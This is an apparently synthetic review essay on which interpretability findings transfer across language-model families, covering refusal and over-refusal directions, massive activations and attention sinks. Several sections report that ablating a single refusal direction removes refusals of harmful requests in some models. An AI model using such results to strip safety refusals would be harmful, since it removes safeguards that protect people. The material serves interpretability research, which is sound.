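Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied this question mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrapped harmless, sensitive and harmful texts in up to 12 tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and keyword identification. For each task, they computed one direction for refusals of harmful requests and another for over-refusals. They measured the share of each set of directions that a single best direction could capture. A share of 100% would mean the directions for all tasks lie along one line, while six perpendicular directions of equal length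 would give 17%.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The percentages measure how well the tasks' directions line up, not shares of refusals. For harmful requests, the result is similar in all three families, which supports a common direction. The contrast with over-refusal is large only in Llama. From Llama alone, one would have concluded that over-refusal has no common direction, but in Qwen its common direction is almost as clear as the one for refusing harmful requests.

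The average directions for the two kinds of refusal were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the direction for harmful requests in Llama, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25% and correct refusals from 65% to 20%. So even in Llama, the family with the clearest contrast, the two kinds of refusal overlap enough that changing one changes the other.

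One finding that did replicate well in all three models was that middle-layer activations grouped mainly by task, with refused requests close to answered requests of the same task. Maskey and colleagues ran each evaluation once and give no estimate of the variation between runs, so the margins of 4 and 6 points may not be distinguishable from zero. They also say over-refusal was hard to elicit, which limited their analysis to a few tasks.

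### Refusals for lack of knowledge

A model may also refuse because it does not know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts to compare these refusals with safety refusals. The prompts in each set share a template, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. One names a fictional person, so the model cannot know the answer. Another names a real and sensitive target, so the model should not answer. The other two are controls that the model can answer properly.

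The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a copy of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed a direction as the difference in means between the refused prompts and their controls. In all the models, the two directions were most similar at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network. Their cosine similarity there was 0.79 in Llama and Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma.

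Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the common direction, midway between the two, and a perpendicular remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, which they take as evidence that it dominates. This adds less than it seems to. For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c, the length of the part along the midway direction is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, each has a component of length 0.94 along their average direction. For perpendicular vectors, that length would still be 0.71. The common part is large, but its size follows directly from the cosine similarities.

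The probe experiment is more informative. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from controls also separated knowledge refusals from controls, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals separated safety refusals from controls with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All six models showed this asymmetry. Safety refusals seem to depend mostly on the shared component, while knowledge refusals involve something more specific.

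The activations for the two kinds of refusal separated along the specific component only in the final layers. When Son and colleagues decoded the directions from their retrained Llama into words, the common one favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions contrasted words about availability, such as "presently", with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The order of the layers fits this account, but the probe asymmetry was already present in early layers, so some information about the grounds must exist before the last few.

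These similarities are higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found for most pairs of categories, partly because the prompts are better matched. If one category is about crime and another about missing information, a difference in means also captures the difference in topic, which makes the two directions less similar. Son and colleagues removed most of that effect by using the same template for all prompts, and they also reported results from the layer with the highest agreement. Their prompts are unusually clear cases because the study kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

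The overlap between the two kinds of refusal transferred across the three families, but the effect of steering was less uniform. Adding either direction increased refusals strongly in the retrained Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma.

### Harmfulness as a separate direction

In every model family, subtracting the averages in the original contrast mixes two differences. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in content, and the model also refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might therefore represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

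According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. Interventions on the two directions had separable effects, and a model could still represent a request as harmful when it failed to refuse it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-OSS 20B. The harmfulness direction at the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. The similarity was 0.98 when both were computed at the request, mainly because the two contrasts used overlapping sets of prompts, and 0.49 during the model's written reasoning. Claims about whether harmfulness and refusal share a direction therefore mean little without the token positions where the directions were computed.

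### What refusal responds to in four families

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, researchers can ask what information causes a refusal. In a September 2026 preprint, Reblitz-Richardson examines whether refusals in OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B draw on the same broad moral information that each model uses to judge actions as right or wrong, or only on a narrower signal of harm.

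His main test uses pairs of requests with similar wording, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's money and a request for help managing it honestly. He replaces activations from one request with activations from the other and measures how far the refusal direction's value changes. He then repeats the swap with only k directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The transfer coefficient is

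R(k) = effect of swapping k directions / effect of the full swap

A coefficient of 1 would mean those k directions carry all the relevant information. In OLMo-3, the coefficients for refusal and for moral judgement diverged as k increased.

| Moral directions swapped (k) | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

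Swapping the harmfulness direction alone gave a coefficient of 0.33 for refusal, about as much as swapping any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm and depends little on the model's wider moral information. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions.

In Llama, by contrast, the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on broad moral content. In Qwen, the moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, and the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.38, so refusal responds to more than harm, but 19 pairs were too few to say how much more. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational and suggests that refusal responds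 to harm.

Ablating a single refusal direction also had different effects in the four models.

| Model | What refusal mainly responds to | Effect of ablating one direction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | harm | refusals fell from 57.5% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | more than harm, extent unresolved | refusals fell from 100% to 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | broad moral content | refusals fell from 90% to 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | harm (correlation only) | at most 4% of refusals changed coherently |

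In Llama, the ablation also lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. This fits the finding that Llama's refusals draw on moral content, since removing a direction that carries such content would also affect moral judgement. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, accuracy stayed within the range of the random controls.

The preprint has a single author, Reblitz-Richardson, who bases the central causal claim on OLMo-3 alone and treats the results for the other models as a consistency check. The OLMo-3 test used only 42 pairs, and for a closely related comparison of refusal and judgement, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The contrast with Llama also depends on the layer. At layer 12, where he measured Llama, OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than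 in the table. The two models still differ at that layer, but "harm in one, morality in the other" overstates the difference.

The result of an ablation also depends on how it is done. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the same direction in OLMo-3 using a different version of the test, the model did not stop refusing. Out of 100 harmful requests, it refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. Agreement or disagreement between model families is hard to interpret when two studies have ablated the direction in different ways.

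Some findings did hold across models. In all four, activations at the token where the answer begins varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens in the request. In the three models where the refusal and moral judgement directions were compared, they also had little in common at that token, although the margin in Qwen was thin.

The origin of the direction is less clear. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3's chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the corresponding direction in the base model, and he infers that post-training largely built it. But a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse many requests and that refusal directions from chat models work in them. Both could be right if a base model responds to the new direction without using it much. If post-training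 does build the direction, differences between model families are unsurprising.

### The GPT-OSS exception

Reblitz-Richardson estimated three refusal directions in GPT-OSS 20B and tested each on held-out requests. Ablating the direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Ablating the direction estimated at the last token of the model's reasoning turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, so he did not count it as a success. A study that only counted stock refusal phrases would have recorded this last result as a strong confirmation, which is why studies also need to check output quality.

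No single direction he tried accounted for refusal in GPT-OSS, but a wider search could still find one. Arditi and colleagues compared candidates from every layer and template token, and Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to find directions that averaging misses.

If the exception is real, it may be partly because the model reasons before it answers, which gives it many more tokens in which to determine whether to refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven of the harmless requests he tried, so its response could evidently still change after it had processed the prompt. Maskey and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2025) as finding that the refusal direction extends to reasoning models, though with added complexity. If that is right, reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS also has a mixture-of-experts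 architecture and its own chat format and post-training, and we cannot tell from one model which of these differences matters.

A distributed mechanism can still rely on a single direction, because many components can write to the same direction and ablating it affects all of them. In OLMo-3, ablating one direction eliminated refusals, even though it took 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the heads' measured contribution to it. In GPT-OSS, the contributions may instead be spread over several directions or over the tokens of the reasoning.

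The 2026 studies added more detail about families already tested than evidence from new ones. Joad et al., Maskey et al. and Son et al. all used Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which were in the 2024 sample. If we count each developer once, a single direction has controlled refusal to a substantial degree in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Yi and OLMo, and has failed in GPT-OSS. With one failure in six, the upper bound on the share of exceptions is 58%, slightly higher than the 53% after the original study.

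## Massive activations: widespread, but different in size and effect

Massive activations are easier to look for than a refusal direction because the search needs only ordinary text, not contrasting prompts. Several groups have searched models from many developers and found a few enormous values in most of them. The size of these values varies by a factor of thousands, and removing them destroys some models but barely affects others.

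### The definition and the bias account

Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if it is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state, which contains the vectors of all the tokens at a layer. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, the hidden state has about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

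The researchers found that the values always occupied a few fixed coordinates, but that the tokens carrying them varied from model to model:

- only the first token in Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2
- the first token and the first full stop or newline in Llama 2 7B
- the first token, punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", in Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Falcon 40B and Phi-2.

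The three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different groups, so the affected tokens can change even within one generation of a family.

Massive activations differ from outlier features, an earlier finding. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is moderately large (above 6) for many tokens, whereas a massive activation is extremely large for very few. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none shared a coordinate with a massive activation.

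"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" explains massive activations as implicit biases. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the layer adds the same bias b whatever its input. Massive activations are also nearly constant. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the massive activations with fixed values in the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is when predicting text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Replacing the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their averages left its perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and its accuracy on five benchmarks at 68.9%. Replacing them with zeros made the perplexity infinite and cut accuracy to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number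 of ordinary activations did not hurt performance. The model therefore depends on these values being present, but not on their small variations from text to text.

Sun and colleagues also suggest why the values appear on particular tokens. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, so it is a convenient place to store a constant value. Punctuation carries little meaning, so overwriting it loses little information.

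### How the values form and disappear

Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team, worked out the four-step mechanism that produces these values in Llama 2 7B. They report that other Llama and Qwen models share the general mechanism but differ in the details.

1. Alignment. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards one particular direction, s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when the researchers placed them first. Full stops and newlines reach the same direction because in early layers they attend mainly to themselves.
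2. Amplification. An early feed-forward block produces huge values in a few coordinates for any token that points along s.
3. Transport. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers. The blocks there add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the values hardly change.
4. Cancellation. One or more late blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign.

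The amplification comes from the design of the feed-forward block. Llama and Qwen compute two linear projections of the normalized input x, pass one of them through a nonlinear function and multiply the two together. For the affected tokens, the nonlinear function changes its input very little, so the block's output is close to a sum of products of two linear functions of x. That makes it quadratic in x. In the coordinates that spike, one term dominates:

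output(k) ≈ λ(k) (s · x)²

The number λ(k) is the strength of amplification in coordinate k, and s has length one. Normalization gives x a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The output therefore also equals λ(k) × d × cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s.

Suppose d is 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, and λ is 0.6. A token that points exactly along s produces an output of about 2,460. For a token that points in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages 0.6. The same weights therefore produce an enormous value for a few tokens and an ordinary one for the rest.

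The spiking coordinates all respond to nearly the same direction s, so they rise together in fixed proportions. The four values from Llama 2 7B fit this pattern if the two larger ones belong to one token and the two smaller ones to another, since 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7. Each later block normalizes the vectors before using them. If we ignore signs and the much smaller coordinates, the first pair becomes (55.1, 32.5) and the second becomes (55.0, 32.7), so the two tokens end up almost identical even though one had values three times as large. This explains how these tokens can supply a constant. It also explains why the size of a massive activation can vary so freely, since making it larger has almost no effect on what later blocks compute once it dominates the vector.

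Shangwen Sun and colleagues also located the blocks that add the massive activations and the blocks that cancel them. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks, and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Total blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
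| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six models, feed-forward blocks add the massive activations. This happens 6% to 10% of the way through Llama 2 and 10% to 19% of the way through the Qwen models, so the relative depth matches only loosely. In every model, blocks in the last 7% cancel these activations, but the type of block varies. In Qwen3 14B, an attention block does all the cancelling.

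### A survey of 24 newer checkpoints

The mechanism was worked out on ordinary dense models from two developers. Chen and colleagues surveyed a wider range, and their main analysis covers 24 checkpoints from eight families: Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL (which also takes images), Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Ling and GPT-OSS. Four of these families come from Alibaba and two from Google, so the survey represents only four developers. The four Ling checkpoints are stages in the training of one model.

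The researchers ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through every model and recorded each model's largest absolute activation. This peak was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 checkpoints. For four models, they repeated the measurement on smaller samples of the texts, and the peaks kept the same order of magnitude, so the results probably do not depend on a few unusual texts.

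They count 20 of the 24 checkpoints as having massive activations. The table below gives their published figures for some of these models, with ratios calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Largest activation | Median in that token's vector | Ratio | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | fails |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 | passes |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | fails |
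| Qwen3.5 27B | 167 | 0.225 | 742 | passes |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | passes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 | passes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | passes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | passes |

Qwen2.5 1.5B fails despite its large peak because the other coordinates in the same vector are also fairly large. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 2 2B are marked as passing, but their printed ratios are below the threshold of 1,000, and Gemma 2 2B's is far below it. These models may contain a qualifying activation somewhere else, or the table may contain errors. On the printed figures alone, 18 of the 24 pass.

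The choice of median also matters. Chen and colleagues divide by the median of a single token's vector, whereas the original definition uses the median over all tokens. Their table also gives the cutoff for the largest 10% of activations. For Qwen2.5 1.5B this cutoff is only 1.37, far below the peak token's median of 13.9, so it must cover other tokens too. If it covers the whole layer, the layer's median is below 1.37 and the ratio is above 5,800, so Qwen2.5 1.5B would pass easily. By the same reasoning, Gemma 2 2B would have a ratio of at least 1,280 and pass as well.

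Qwen3.5 is then the only family in real doubt. Three of its four checkpoints fail by the published count, and the fourth fails on its printed figures. The family's largest activations range from the hundreds to the low thousands, whereas the maximum in Gemma 3 27B is 696,320. Values that large overflow float16, a common 16-bit number format with a maximum of about 65,500, and Gemma 3 models have produced infinite values when engineers ran them in it.

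### What goes with a larger or smaller peak

Within one family, larger models usually have larger peak activations. The peak in Qwen2.5 rises from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, however, the 9-billion-parameter model has a lower peak than the 2-billion-parameter one.

Peak activation depends more on a model's generation than on its size. Among Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the peak is 13,248 in Qwen2.5, at least 17,664 in Qwen3 and 956 in Qwen3.5. Chen and colleagues do not identify the cause of the drop. Qwen3.5 also replaced attention in three quarters of its layers, but the survey cannot separate the effect of that change from differences in training. Peaks rose sharply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, although the comparison is between base models and instruction-tuned ones.

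Instruction tuning seems to have little effect on massive activations. In Qwen2.5 it left the peak unchanged at 1.5 billion parameters, raised it by 0.5% at 7 billion and lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32 billion. Massive activations therefore come mainly from pretraining, unlike the refusal direction, which may depend heavily on post-training.

In both pairs that Chen and colleagues compared, the mixture-of-experts model had a much lower peak activation than the dense model of similar size. The peak was 1,512 in the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 30B and 35,328 in the dense Qwen3 32B, which is 23.4 times as high. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the dense model's peak was 14.0 times as high. Both pairs come from Alibaba, and the models in a pair may also differ in training. Other mixture-of-experts models have high peaks, so the architecture does not by itself keep activations small. GPT-OSS 20B, for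 example, reaches 43,008, which is higher than any dense Qwen model in the survey.

Chen and colleagues also describe two patterns across layers. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the largest activation jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows gradually and often peaks in later layers. The researchers identified these patterns by eye and consider both consistent with the amplifier mechanism. The jump clearly fits, but gradual growth fits less well, because an account in which one or two early blocks add nearly the whole value does not explain why the activation keeps growing afterwards.

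### Removing them ruins some models and not others

The original zeroing test covered only Llama 2 7B and 13B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on a much wider range of models, again setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, massive activations set to zero |
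|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Zeroing the massive activations makes Llama 2 7B useless but raises Falcon 2 11B's perplexity by only 8%, although both models predict text well when left intact. The effect also varies within the Gemma 3 family, where the same test badly damages the 4-billion-parameter model but hardly affects the next smaller and next larger models.

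Replacing the values with their averages, however, did almost no harm in any of the models. This supports the finding that massive activations are nearly constant, but the finding that models cannot work without them did not hold up well.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged by zeroing their massive activations. The damage tended to be greater in models where these values rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly, as they do in Llama 2 7B but not in Falcon 2 11B, where they rise in several steps. The original Gemma 7B is an exception, because its values peak in the last layer and zeroing them is still disastrous.

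The test itself might explain part of this pattern, because it zeroes the values only once, where they first appear. This removes them permanently if a single early block creates them, but if later blocks keep adding to them, as the steps in Falcon 2 11B suggest, the model can partly rebuild them. A small effect could then mean that the ablation was incomplete, not that the values were unnecessary. Zeroing them after every layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

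One model in the study, OLMo 2 7B, had no massive activations, although the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B from July 2024 has them and depends on them. The amplifier mechanism could explain the difference, because OLMo 2's output normalization limits how much a block can add in one step. But OLMo 2 also normalizes queries and keys, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of output normalization.

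Normalizing a block's output is not sufficient to keep activations small. Gemma 3 normalizes its block outputs, yet it has the largest activations in Chen and colleagues' survey. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced Gemma 3's extreme values to the output normalization itself. The normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so a large scale can produce a large output.

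The choice of input can also hide massive activations. Many models expect a special marker at the beginning of every text, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues left out by default. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when they included the marker. The Gemma models also predicted text worse without it, so a fair test of this family should include it.

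Owen and colleagues also retested a remedy based on the bias account. If models develop massive activations because they lack a suitable bias, adding one should make the activations unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had added a learned key and value to each attention head of GPT-2 before training, and the massive activations did not form. Owen and colleagues got a similar reduction in GPT-2, but not in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the additions and 1,512 with them. In that model, the added key attracted attention only from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention returned to the first token. The model may not have used the added bias, so this result is stronger evidence against the remedy than against the bias account.

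### Do they occur in every token?

Researchers have mostly found massive activations in a few tokens, although both definitions above allow them in any number. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that they occur in every token in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

The disagreement may largely be about definitions. Fahradyan and colleagues add up the three largest activations in each token's vector and average the sums over tokens, rather than applying the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 times the median. One extreme token can produce a high average by itself. For example, if the sum is 4,000 for the first of 100 tokens and 10 for each of the others, the average is about 50. Their evidence that every token is affected comes instead from plots of individual tokens, which show large values throughout the text,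 but they do not check these values against the thresholds.

A coordinate that is large in every token is more like an outlier feature than a massive activation in the original sense, so Fahradyan and colleagues may have found a different phenomenon, or a mixture of the two. Owen and colleagues give Fahradyan's claim some support for Gemma 3. Using the original thresholds, they found massive activations in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", not only on the first token and punctuation, but still not on every token. Counting the tokens that meet the original thresholds in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 would settle the question.

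Fahradyan and colleagues propose that these values also make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. The network's nonlinear units behave differently on either side of a boundary, and a large coordinate can push a token's vector far from such boundaries. As Pythia 1.4B trained, its large activations grew at about the same time as its resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes in the token embeddings. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut next-token accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it near 41%.

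These experiments confirm that the largest values matter in Pythia, but the proposed explanation is less certain. The mathematical argument for it covers networks without attention or normalization. In a pre-norm transformer, normalization fixes the vector's length before each block uses it, so a larger activation does not simply move the vector further from a boundary.

### How they form in training

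Which coordinates carry massive activations depends largely on chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. They identified the largest coordinates at the token where the activations are strongest, without the usual thresholds, which can miss the same pattern in small models.

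| Pythia 410M | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Across seeds, no coordinate appears twice. The number of affected coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the token that carries them also varied with the seed. Within one run, the coordinates settle early. In the default run, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Because the coordinates vary with the seed, finding different ones in Llama and Qwen is not evidence that the families differ. The same is true of the positions of Trott's attention heads.

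The growth of massive activations is more regular than the choice of coordinates where they appear. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 study that tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in 188 layers of the Pythia models. A single formula with five adjustable parameters fitted the curves with an average R-squared of 0.98. However, the ratio can keep rising while the largest activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster.

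Weight decay, a standard training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, helps determine how large activations become. McClendon and colleagues continued training a checkpoint from near the peak of activation size, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but fell by 11% with it at a constant learning rate. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling.

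They also trained with different strengths of weight decay, λ, and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak. This is one reason for peaks to differ between families, because each developer chooses its own training settings. Weight decay alone could hardly account for the whole range, since a hundredfold difference in peaks would require a ten-thousandfold difference in λ.

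Size also has an effect during training that it doesn't have when the finished model runs. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the error would change if an activation changed slightly. Normalization divides the gradient that reaches a token by the overall size of that token's vector. A token that many others attend to collects gradients from all of them, and a large vector keeps the total small. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time, and the gradient changed as predicted. Removing the largest coordinate changed the vector's size by only about 5%, so in their small model the benefit came from a group of large coordinates. Fully trained Pythia models concentrate the size in fewer coordinates, so the same test might give a different result there.

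### Which claims transfer

Massive activations occur across many model families. Researchers using the thresholds have found them in all ten families tested, each from a different developer: Llama, Mistral, Phi, MPT, Falcon, GPT, Gemma, Qwen, Ling and OLMo. This result puts an upper bound of 26% on the share of developers whose models all lack them. The bound does not apply to individual models. OLMo 2 lacks massive activations and Qwen3.5 has at most borderline ones, although earlier models from both developers had clear examples.

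Claims about the relative depth at which massive activations emerge and disappear transfer only in part. The activations rise in early layers and are cancelled in late layers in Llama and in Qwen up to Qwen3, but they grow gradually in Gemma and Qwen3.5. Claims about their size do not transfer even between generations of one family, so an engineer has to measure it in each new model.

The evidence on what massive activations do is mixed. They are nearly constant in almost every model tested, which supports part of the bias account across families. Whether a model needs them has to be tested separately, and the result for one size of Gemma 3 does not predict the result for the next. Their coordinates cannot be reused from one model to another, since even a new seed changes them.

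## Attention sinks and the design choices that produce them

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a great deal of attention. A sink is typically the first token of a text, whatever that token means. Researchers know more about what causes sinks than about what causes most such findings, because several groups have trained models from scratch while changing one design choice at a time.

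### How researchers found them

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to make chatbots handle very long conversations. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping 1,024 tokens at a time, the model's perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead gave a perplexity of 5.40, and replacing those first four with newlines gave 5.60. The model evidently relied on having tokens in the opening positions, but their content mattered little.

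They repeated the test on four smaller or differently built models.

| Model | Perplexity, recent tokens only | With the first token kept | With the first four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

All four models predict text worse without their opening tokens, but the factor by which perplexity rises ranges from about 1.5 in Falcon to 350 in Llama. Owen and colleagues also found that zeroing massive activations harmed Falcon 7B less than Llama 2 7B. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models typically spread the sink over several initial tokens, but in this table only Llama benefits from keeping more than one.

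### The sink ratio

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the observation into a measurement. Let A(i, k) be the attention weight from token i to token k in one head, for a text of T tokens. The importance of token k is the average attention it receives from itself and every later token:

α(k) = [A(k, k) + A(k+1, k) + … + A(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

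A head has a sink on the first token if that token's importance, α(1), is above 0.3. α(1) is the average attention weight on the first token across all tokens in the text. For example, if the attention weights on the first token in a four-token text are 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, α(1) is 0.5, so the head has a sink. The sink ratio is the share of heads, across all layers, that meet this condition.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and makes the result relatively insensitive to text length, though they still recommend using a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an importance of 0.07, about a quarter of the threshold.

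Shangwen Sun and colleagues use the same threshold and length but count a sink anywhere in the first half of the text, so their ratio for a given model is at least as high as the first-token version. Other researchers report the first-token share, which is the average share of attention on the first token. A sink ratio of 46% means that 46% of heads have a sink, while a first-token share of 46% means that 46% of all attention goes to the first token.

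### Why softmax encourages sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose a head attends to opening brackets, and none of the ten available tokens is a bracket. If all ten have a score of 0, each receives a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token instead has a score of 5, it receives 94% of the attention. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

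Gu and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 3 8B. The first token's residual-stream vector is much longer than other tokens' vectors, but its keys and values are much shorter. A short key would normally produce low scores, since the dot product of a query and a key is

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

The first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so cos θ is large. Gu and colleagues compare it to a key bias that collects spare attention and contributes little to the output.

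According to Xiao and colleagues, the first token becomes an attention sink because every later token can attend to it. The same explanation has been suggested for its massive activations.

A direct test supported the softmax explanation. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that they trained with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and does not make the weights sum to one.

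### Where and when sinks appear

Attention sinks are very common in released models. Gu and colleagues measured the sink ratio on natural text, random tokens and a single repeated token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

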